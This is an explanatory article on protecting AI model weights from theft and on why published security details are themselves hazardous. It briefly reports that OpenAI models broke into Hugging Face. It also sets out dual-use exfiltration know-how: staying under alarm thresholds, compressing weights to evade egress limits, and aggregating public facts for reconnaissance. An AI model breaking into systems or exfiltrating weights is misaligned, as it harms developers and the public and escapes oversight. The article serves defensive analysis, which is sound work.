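# Protecting AI model weights from theft: why details of the security are themselves hazardous

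## What are model weights, and how can information about their protection be a hazard?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, uses billions of these numbers to calculate what comes next in a text. Nearly everything the model can do depends on their values. Many developers of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, keep the weights on guarded servers. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, so they can use the model without having a copy of its weights.

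Anyone who copied a model's weights and had enough computing power could run the model on their own terms. Security staff use the term "exfiltration" for copying data out of a protected system without permission, and preventing it has become a field of its own. A good account of how a company guards its weights helps people who need to judge its security, but also people who want to get past it.

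### Why one copied file matters so much

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND looked only at the weights, partly because they combine the results of the large investments in computing, data and research needed to train a frontier model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

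A thief who has the weights skips all that and still needs only two things, according to RAND. One is the model's architecture, its structure before training begins, which a thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These are rough figures from 2024, but making a model costs so much more than running it that better figures would hardly change the point.

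The weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial sellers. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why in the case of open-weight models, which developers deliberately let anyone download. Hosting sites can take such a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Someone who steals a copy can do the same, and the developer may not know who has it.

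The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Monitoring, account bans and filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The weights do include the developer's training to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds them can train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones, and they could presumably use a stolen model the same way. The spread of a dangerous capability to people or states that did not have it is usually called proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy.

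How much a theft adds to proliferation depends on what people can already download. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, freely available models will catch up with a stolen one fairly quickly. But a year is still a long time for a thief to have a capability that only the developer shares, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could erase years of one country's technological advantage over another.

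### Who might try, and RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, then worked out what it would take to stop each one. It used the results to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | What sets the level apart |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Sound use of ordinary commercial products |
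| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Industry best practice applied everywhere, with no blind spots |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Far fewer ways to reach the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Critical protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
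| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states put first | Near-total isolation of the weights, and eight independent layers |

Insiders have access through their jobs that an outside attacker would have to gain. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The SL2 threat model excludes them, yet RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. RAND says the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but a top-priority operation gets people, money and patience that the others do not.

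The scale is a calibration tool and does not specify which models need which protection. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

By 2026 the scale was in use beyond the report it came from. People drafting security standards for AI data centres call their target "SL5". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) builds a parallel five-level scale for research know-how, matched to the same classes of attacker. Developers' safety policies often define their security goals in a similar way, by naming the attackers they mean to stop. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and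 insiders, which is roughly the SL3 group, and that others make no public security commitment at all. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. AI models can be intruders too. DW reported in July 2026 that OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### How a description of locks can be dangerous

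The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", defines it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance of its spreading, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition leaves out false information, which can also do damage.

A description of security fits what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, information that makes an opponent stronger and so a greater threat. In his example, a burglar has a better chance of success if he knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. Neither fact is harmful in itself, unlike the more familiar examples of hazardous information, which Bostrom calls data hazards. With a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, the danger is in the text itself.

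Suppose a company with 700 employees discloses in a public document that seven people can approve access to its model weights, and names the team they work in. An attacker who would have had to investigate all 700 employees can now focus on those seven, even though the document contains no weights and no information about weapons or hacking.

How dangerous that sentence is depends on what the model can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing it raises the yearly chance of a theft from 2 percent to 3 percent. If the model only translates restaurant menus, the extra percentage point is a modest commercial risk. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, it is an extra one-in-a-hundred chance each year that a thief gets that help. A document can therefore be a proliferation hazard even if it contains no dangerous capability itself. The hazard can also grow after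 publication, because the company may use the same security to protect a more capable model. If the company releases the weights openly, the hazard disappears, since, as RAND notes, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

The sentence also helps an attacker more if the defence relied heavily on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, is that only the key should need to stay secret.

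Bostrom argues that information can still do harm after it becomes public. An attacker has to search among a vast number of possible approaches, so pointing out the promising ones helps even if each was already known. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Clumsy secrecy can also create one, because an opponent who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth finding.

Calling a security detail an information hazard means that publishing it risks harm, but the benefits may still outweigh that risk. In his paper, Bostrom lists ways that knowledge can cause harm and explicitly declines to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

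Releasing the weights themselves often comes up in the same arguments. This gives people the model's capabilities directly, and it has real benefits: researchers can examine the model, and people can adapt it to languages and uses that its developer ignored. The debate over open release is about whether the public should have the model at all, and a description of its security matters only once someone has decided that the public should not have it.

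The other is publishing research that helps people build a similar model. RAND's 2026 report calls this know-how algorithmic insights and describes it as spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A rival who learns a better training method still has to find the data and computers and train a model, while a thief who learns how to reach the weights can skip that work but gets nothing unless the theft succeeds.

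### What has actually been taken

In 2024, RAND reported that at least one model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly, and "arguably" a second had too. It cites press reports from March 2023 on Meta's LLaMA and from January 2024 on a model from the French company Mistral. RAND does not explain the "arguably". The headline it cites describes the Mistral model as close to GPT-4 but not equal to it, so the doubt may be about whether that model was among the most capable.

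Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with the finding on leaks. In a leak, the file ends up where outsiders can get it, through a mistake or because someone who properly held it passed it on, while in a theft, someone takes it without permission. An employee who copies the weights and posts them online has arguably done both. The distinction still matters for reading the record, because a public leak is visible, whereas a state that steals a model has every reason to keep quiet.

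The lack of recorded thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. However, terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed, and RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. It is impossible to tell from the record which consideration matters more.

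Press coverage in 2026 used the words "theft" and "leak" for several events in which, as far as the reports show, nobody copied any weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in an incident database. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that its author understood the weights to be the dangerous part of Claude and believed they had not leaked, and it asks for correction if that is wrong. The author also considered whether starting a discussion would do extra damage, and assumed it would not because the news was already everywhere. That assumption is sensible, but Bostrom's concept of attention hazard puts it in question, because drawing attention to information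 can add risk even when the information is already public.

In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had restricted the model to about forty companies, and said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems. One security executive told Fortune that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, which made a leak close to inevitable. The group was reportedly using a model that still ran on somebody else's servers. A developer can cut off that kind of access once it finds it, but it can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights and can run the model themselves.

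The "model theft" in the OECD entry's title is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. In September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND's 2024 report reasonably lists distillation among the threats to weights, since it can give a competitor valuable abilities. But the competitor has to train the imitation itself and never obtains the original weights. Keeping server-room access details secret does little to stop distillation, because a customer can collect the answers it needs by asking the model many questions.

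### The dilemma as RAND states it

RAND accepts that AI companies have to keep some details of their security private. The companies hold a good deal of information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", and RAND says they are right to develop their own threat models and defences. RAND's SL4 measures include designating which details of the weight security system are sensitive, so that staff know what to protect.

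RAND objects to leaving the whole matter inside the company, because if dangerous weights were stolen, one security team's idiosyncratic judgements could harm people far beyond the firm who had no say in them. The team could rely on its own judgement if the firm were risking only its own money. RAND concludes that policymakers must be able to engage with companies about how they manage the risk, which requires a shared understanding of how much security particular measures actually provide. RAND published a general vocabulary, including a list of 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting closer to the weights), that outsiders can use without knowing any one company's defences.

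A shared vocabulary lets a company claim SL3 and a regulator understand the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on details of the defences, some of which the company cannot responsibly publish.

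## How does a description of security help a thief?

Stealing a model's weights takes several steps, and a thief who fails at any of them usually gets nothing. A published detail about the defences may make one step easier or save the thief from trying a hopeless route. The harm depends on which step the detail affects and how hard that step was before.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages an attacker must complete. The number of stages varies between versions, but five are enough to describe the theft of weights: reconnaissance, entry, wider access, reaching the weights, and exfiltration.

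Reconnaissance is the stage in which the attacker gathers information about the target. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists what they look for, including the security products a company runs, who does which job, which suppliers can connect to its network, its working hours, and when it takes delivery of hardware. Some of this is on company websites, social media and hiring pages.

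Public information can affect which target an attacker picks. According to CISA's *Russian Activity Webinar Slides*, Russian hackers who went after American energy companies had target lists that matched ones published by industry organisations. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018), an alert on attacks against the same industry, shows how an innocent web page can help an attacker. The attackers downloaded a small photo from a public human resources page. At full size, the photo showed the models and status of control equipment in the background.

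The same attackers got in by first breaking into smaller organisations, such as suppliers, that had weaker security and existing relationships with the real targets. A list of suppliers is therefore useful to a thief at the entry stage, even if it contains nothing about the company's own defences.

An attacker who has just broken into a company's network often has only the access of one ordinary employee or one minor machine. At that stage, a description of the security mostly saves the attacker effort. If the company has announced that no staff laptop can connect to the servers holding the weights, the attacker can stop looking for a route through laptops. Each failed attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion, so an attacker who can rule out routes is less likely to be detected.

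To reach the weights, a thief needs to know which people and machines can read them, so learning about the seven approvers in the earlier example would help more than learning the approval rule. To exfiltrate the weights, the thief wants to know how much data can leave before anybody notices. According to MITRE, attackers also read security companies' reports on the attackers' own earlier campaigns, and may change their behaviour as a result.

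A determined attacker can often do without published information. RAND advises companies aiming for SL3 to assume that an attacker may have spent longer studying the system than the people who built it. A state agency with two years will probably work out most of what it could have read in a public document, so the document only saves it some time. But the same document may make theft possible for a criminal group that would otherwise have given up after three weeks.

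### Which details help most

MITRE advises companies to limit what they publish about the machine-learning technology in their products, and to consider limiting information about locations and researchers' names. Attackers use such information to choose targets and tailor attacks. But a company that followed this advice strictly would find it very hard to publish research or hire. Distinguishing between kinds of detail is more practical, because some help an attacker far more than others.

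The table runs from the least useful kind to the most useful. The order and the lifetimes are judgements based on how intrusions work, and there will be exceptions.

| Kind of detail | What an attacker gains | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|
| That a control exists | Little, since a capable attacker expects it | Years |
| What it covers | Which systems it leaves out | Months or years, until the company adds or moves systems |
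| Its settings | How to stay inside the limits | Until the company changes them, which may take minutes |
| Its exceptions | A way past the control that the company itself allows | As long as the business reason lasts, often years |
| Who administers it | Whom to deceive, bribe or impersonate | Until those people change jobs |
| Known gaps | A way in that works today | Until a fix, which may take days for software and years for hardware |

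A capable attacker already assumes that a frontier developer encrypts its weights and logs who uses them, so confirming this gives away little. A full list of protected systems helps a thief more, because it also shows which systems are unprotected. RAND quotes Mark Dowd's view that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach, and in this view, someone who knows what is exposed will eventually find a flaw in it.

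Knowing the exceptions to a security control helps a thief more than knowing its settings, because an exception is a case where the company has already decided to let something past the control. If two people must approve every copy of the weights except during emergency repairs, an attacker who knows about the exception has a reason to wait for an emergency or cause one.

Administrators' names are even more useful to a thief, because one administrator often looks after several controls and a company can't replace a person as easily as it can change a password. MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) lists three hacking groups, Kimsuky, Sandworm Team and Silent Librarian, that collected the names of employees at their targets. MITRE says that preventive controls cannot easily stop this, because it happens outside the company's own systems, and recommends reducing how much information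 outsiders can see.

Some of the details that help a thief most are useful only briefly. A known gap is the most dangerous item in the table, but it is worthless once the company has fixed it. Settings are often easy to change, so a company that discovers a leak may be able to replace the leaked value the same day. A list of the people who run the system, however, may stay accurate for years, and few companies would reorganise a department because a conference talk revealed who works in it.

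### Multiplying the stages

Even a modest detail can matter, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a theft has five stages, the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, and success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of getting through all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 percent. If a published document raises the chance at two of the stages to 80 percent, the total becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 8 percent, which is more than double the original risk.

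In practice, stages are rarely independent, and assuming they are usually makes the defence look better than it is. One administrator's stolen login might get an attacker through three stages at once. RAND asks for independent layers of security at its higher levels, and two layers that depend on the same login count as only one. An attacker who learns that they share a login knows to target it.

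The 50 percent average may also cover very different attackers. If half are experts who pass each stage 90 percent of the time and half are beginners who pass 10 percent of the time, the average for each stage is still 50 percent. But about 30 percent of attempts succeed instead of 3 percent, and experts account for nearly all the successes.

RAND notes that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. With the numbers above, ten independent attempts have about a 27 percent chance of producing at least one theft without the document, and about a 57 percent chance with it. However, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then tighten security before the next one.

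The calculation also assumed that the document helped at only two of the five stages, which multiplies the original risk by about two and a half. A description of the whole system might raise the attacker's chance of success at every stage to 80 percent. The attacker would then succeed overall 33 percent of the time, which is more than ten times the original risk. A complete account of a company's defences can therefore be much more dangerous than an account of any one part.

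### What a speed limit gives away

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a secure environment, illustrates the difference between announcing a control and revealing its settings. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, even a thief who could use the whole allowance would need 200 days to take them all.

Announcing that such a limit exists, as Anthropic has done, does little to help an attacker. The attacker learns that a quick bulk copy won't work, which a competent one would have expected anyway. Some attackers may try another company instead.

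The threshold itself is more valuable. If an alarm goes off at 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker who doesn't know the number has to guess. Stealing 2,000 gigabytes of weights at 50 gigabytes a day would take 40 days but set off the alarm on the first, while stealing them at 1 gigabyte a day would avoid the alarm but take about five and a half years. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just under it and finish in a little over 200 days. Revealing the rule behind the alarm can help an attacker even more, because they can work out which kinds of traffic don't trigger it at all.

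If hardware physically prevents more than 10 gigabytes from leaving each day, a thief who knows the limit still can't exceed it. RAND includes hardware limits of this kind in Security Level 4 (SL4). Knowing the limit does help the thief plan, because they can work out that stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take 200 days of undetected access and judge whether that is realistic.

Those 200 days give the defenders time to notice the theft. If they have a 1 percent chance of noticing it each day, the thief has only about a 13 percent chance of finishing undetected. But this assumes that the thief has to move all 2 terabytes.

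### How small can a stolen model get?

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked how much easier it becomes to steal a model's weights if the thief compresses them first. Companies already shrink models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run, and the researchers asked how much smaller a thief could make the weights if the only aim was to get the file out. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the server and had to send the weights out over the network undetected.

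An attacker could reportedly compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the time for a theft from months to days. In the example above, sixteenfold compression shrinks the 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes and shortens the theft from 200 days to 12.5. With the same 1 percent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success rises from about 13 percent to about 88 percent. Hundredfold compression would shorten the theft to two days.

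The lower figure has better support than the higher one. It comes from a small model with 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model with about 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at roughly tenfold compression, on a test where random guessing gets about 25. This doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress, because the set-up favoured the smaller model. Other measurements by the team suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. The most extreme compression figures rest on those measurements, and the researchers did not run full evaluations on the large model they used.

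The theft times are also calculated, since nobody in the study stole anything. They apply to a hypothetical model about the size of GPT-4 and assume 32-fold compression, which the researchers call extreme. They also leave out the chance that defenders would notice the compression work on their servers. The exact times are uncertain, but even sixteenfold compression, which is better supported, would matter a great deal to a company that had based its egress limit on the full size of the file.

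The team tested three defences:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training raised the difficulty by a modest 3 to 10 percent.
- **Changing the weights at regular intervals**, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. The researchers found a way to get round this. They demonstrated it on part of a model, and recovering a whole one looked much harder.
- **Adding a forensic watermark**, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the company stored that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but the team didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

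Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is cheap and works well. It can help the owner recognise a stolen copy and find out where it came from, though it doesn't prevent theft. They also describe strict upload limits as among the simplest and most effective defences.

The study also shows how a detail can become more dangerous after publication. A company that published its 10-gigabyte limit when a theft would have taken 200 days might reasonably have thought it was giving away little. If sixteenfold compression works on its model, a theft under the same limit would take less than two weeks.

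### Adding harmless facts together

Facts from different places can combine in the same way, which security specialists call aggregation. IOActive, a security consultancy, warns that outsiders can use job advertisements to infer what kind of software a company runs, how carefully it develops its own, and which other firms it works with. *SAFE-AI*, a guide to securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), points out that academic papers can disclose how a model works, and that reconnaissance using only public material is difficult to prevent.

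A hypothetical company advertises for someone with experience in a particular access-control product. One of its engineers mentions in a conference talk that all the weights are now at a single site. The acknowledgements in a research paper name four members of the storage team, and a court filing in a contract dispute identifies the firm that maintains the building. A careful reviewer might approve any one of these disclosures, and each may have had a different reviewer. Anyone who collects all four knows what protects the weights, where they are, who looks after them and which outside firm can get into the building.

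The main protection against thieves collecting useful facts from public documents used to be that the work was tedious. If the facts are scattered across 3,000 documents, a person who spends ten minutes on each needs 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If the documents average 5,000 tokens, an AI model can process all 15 million tokens for less than $75 at the price RAND estimated in 2024.

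Attackers already use AI for reconnaissance. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an operator whom the company links to Russian espionage used AI to gather information from public sources and build lists of people to send deceptive emails. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many in government or defence. In another case, a criminal apparently linked to the ShinyHunters group seems to have researched specific targets by collecting submissions to bug-bounty programmes, which pay people who report security flaws. In the same set of cases, one breach of a software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

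None of these intrusions involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they probably understate what attackers could do with the best AI available. But case studies can't show how well the same attackers would have done without AI.

Anthropic concludes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, because AI makes unusual systems easy to understand. This is convincing for anything an attacker can examine over the internet, but less so for an internal alarm threshold or a list of exceptions, which an AI agent can't look up unless somebody has published it.

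### Has this happened to an AI company?

As far as the public record shows, nobody has traced a theft or intrusion at an AI company to security details that the company had published.

The closest case is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source and documents, a handful of people gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Gizmodo reports that the group used several kinds of information and access to guess where the model was online. They used bots to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for information about unreleased models. They also had information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, and one member had some access through work for an Anthropic contractor.

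This was a successful use of aggregation. But the information from Mercor, which Fortune describes as knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, came from a leak, not from Anthropic's own publications. The incident was also not a theft of weights. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

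A more recent case also suggests that thieves did not rely on published details. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals broke into the AI infrastructure company twice in October. The second time, they got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's development machines.

Nobody knows how often a published detail has made the difference between a failed theft and a successful one, so the hazard is an inference from how intrusions work. The inference is reasonable because attackers on energy companies did study public pages, and at least one criminal seems to have studied reports of security flaws. Investigators may not be able to tell when a published detail helped, since a thief reading a careers page looks much like a job applicant. CISA could report the human resources photo only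 because forensic analysis had identified what the attackers were collecting.

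## When does secrecy strengthen a defence, and when does it weaken it?

Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century against keeping every detail of a defence secret, even if some details could help a thief. Many security specialists use "security through obscurity", meaning reliance on attackers not knowing how a defence works, as an insult. Soldiers and spies have usually favoured secrecy. Weight security includes some problems like those cryptographers face and others like those soldiers face.

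### The case against relying on secrets

The classic source is *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist writing in a French military journal. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third was that users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

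Kerckhoffs objected to the secrecy of code books, tables and machines, but not of the key. An army has to give its code books to many officers, so even without a traitor, the enemy might capture a copy in any battle. Kerckhoffs thought this risk was reason enough to condemn the code dictionary the French army was using at the time.

Companies have the same difficulty. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of letting it out in a given year. If five people know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 5 percent. If 500 people know it, a leak is almost certain.

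Secrecy can also hide a weakness from the people who depend on the system. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try reading the message without it. The officer managed it in a few hours, and an enemy could presumably have done the same.

Kerckhoffs wanted the army to adopt a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. He argued that officers who had learned to break ciphers would also avoid the mistakes that ruin good ones.

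In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used". This is a design assumption, and it will often be false. A designer who makes it has to build a system that stays secure even when the enemy knows how it works, and if the enemy turns out to know less, that adds further protection.

### How far the critique applies to AI

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, which considers lessons for AI developers, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. But they object to using obscurity as the main protection, which they think creates a false sense of security. An attacker can still find a flaw that nobody has published.

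Secrecy also keeps out people who might help. Hall and colleagues give the example of NIST, the American standards agency, which chooses encryption methods through competitions where every design is public and anyone may try to break it. Companies then use the winning methods inside products whose overall design they keep secret. An AI developer could likewise protect its weights with well-tested public methods without publishing a plan of its network. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws they find.

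They also want developers to state clearly what a system does not protect against. This would work well for weight security, because a company that says it can stop criminal groups but not a top-priority state operation gives regulators important information and attackers little they can use.

Hall and colleagues think researchers who look for flaws in AI face many of the barriers that security researchers faced decades ago. The terms of service of prominent AI tools discourage outsiders from looking for flaws, and developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. Computer security gradually moved towards coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Hall and colleagues think AI needs a similar process.

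None of this justifies publishing a company's weight security plan. Hall and colleagues write about transparency in AI generally, explicitly set aside how to secure AI, and say that their principles don't require disclosing every detail. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on publishing risky AI research, cautions that concepts from computer security lend themselves especially well to arguments for full disclosure. People who apply those concepts to AI may therefore adopt that conclusion too. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI has more in common with biosecurity, where flaws are hard to fix, than with computer security.

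They do think one problem in AI has no good parallel in security research. If a developer publishes the measure it uses to judge a system, people can game the measure, and the system becomes less useful. But alarm thresholds seem to have the same problem. In the earlier example, a thief who knew that the alarm went off at 10 gigabytes a day could stay just below that limit.

### Which secrets are like keys?

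Kerckhoffs's principle allows for secrets, since the key itself must stay secret. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin, in a comment reproduced on the web page *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". The useful question is which secrets a defence can safely rely on.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. A user can have different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. And if a computer picks the key at random, the user can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, which isn't possible for a design.

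If details of a company's weight security leak, the company can make many of them useless to an attacker. Staff can quickly change an alarm threshold or a guard schedule, and knowledge of a gap is worthless once they fix it. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore not a reason to publish any of these details.

However, they do badly on the second test. A common type of encryption key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, while a guard schedule may have a few dozen sensible ones. A thief who doesn't know an alarm threshold can guess low and move the data slowly. Keeping such details secret is worthwhile, but a company can't rely on them alone.

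A company that keeps details such as thresholds secret also has to change them. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget Kerckhoffs's requirement that users be able to replace the key. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage, because an army may never get round to it during a long campaign. An overworked security team could easily leave the same threshold in place for three years.

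Other parts of weight security are much harder to replace. A data centre takes years to build, a supplier may have no competitor, and an administrator whose name gets out can't take on a new identity. Leaking details about any of these does lasting damage, so by Kerckhoffs's reasoning a defence shouldn't rely on keeping them secret, but the lasting damage is also a good reason not to publish them.

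The Princeton post discusses the similar case of a navy that can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the ship's route. Engineers can build chips that protect a key even when the chip's design is public, but nobody can make a building or a person as secure against attackers who know the details. A company's best course is to plan its defences as if attackers knew such details, and still keep them secret.

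### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to explain why programmers and soldiers disagree about secrecy. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Defenders gain if they learn how to fix a weakness, or if more of them find out that it exists. The comparison gives four cases, which Swire named. The table illustrates them with examples from weight security.

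| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the fact that a company encrypts its weights | Open source: the code of an encryption program that thousands of firms use |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the threshold of an internal alarm | Information sharing: a new flaw in servers that several developers use |

Armies fall into the military case because a commander can tell the troops about a weakness without telling anyone else, and can order them to fix it. A company that sells software to millions of people can't warn only the honest customers or make them install the fix.

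Like the commander, an AI developer gains little by publishing details of how it secures its own staff and network. But it also buys chips and software that thousands of other organisations use. If it finds a flaw in one of these products and keeps quiet, those organisations remain exposed.

Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain when secrecy is useful. The pit works well against a trespasser who has never been there, but badly if the trespasser survives and comes back, or tells friends where it is. Secrecy is therefore most useful against a first attack, and becomes less useful as attackers repeat their attempts, learn from them and share what they learn. The defender can recover some of the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another, but this takes work and the new defence may have faults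 of its own.

Attacks on computers often take little effort to repeat. Swire cites a report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on the American military's systems. He also imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which have traps that permanently disable the program. A hacker with one copy would probably ruin it, but a hacker with many copies could try all twelve.

A developer's public login page is like that program. Anyone can test it thousands of times, so secrets about how it works won't last. An alarm deep inside the network is more like the pit. A thief can test it only after breaking in, and if they guess wrong, they may lose access that took months to get.

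Swire makes an exception for surveillance, where secrecy can work even against repeated attacks. An attacker who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about it. Similarly, an alarm that quietly alerts the security team is easier to keep secret than one that cuts the connection, because the thief can tell when a connection drops. Swire adds that there may be other reasons for openness about surveillance, such as checking that the people doing it obey the law.

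Aitel (2004), replying to Swire on a security mailing list, objected to the comparison with physical security because people can tell whether someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone has hacked them. Anyone relying on a secret may likewise not know that it has leaked. A company could go on trusting its alarm settings for years after someone had copied them, so it should change them on a schedule and not wait for signs of a leak.

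Swire also expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. AI developers have some of the same incentives. Secrecy spares them embarrassment about weak security, while other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. A developer that calls a detail too dangerous to publish may be right, but it also has a self-interested reason to say so.

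### When hiding or lying pays

Game theorists have studied the same choice. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender who can tell the truth about its defences, say nothing or lie. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends the model to several rounds.

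In each round of the longer game, the defender chooses between short-term protection, such as police patrols, and lasting protection, such as walls. It then makes a true statement about the choice, a false one or none at all. The attacker doesn't know which of two types of defender it faces, such as one with a valuable target or one with a less valuable target. It revises its estimate of the defender's type and decides whether to attack.

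In the model, an attack succeeds with probability a/(a + e), where a is the attacker's effort, which is 1 for every attack, and e is the strength of the defence. A defence of strength 1 therefore stops half of all attacks, and one of strength 3 stops three quarters.

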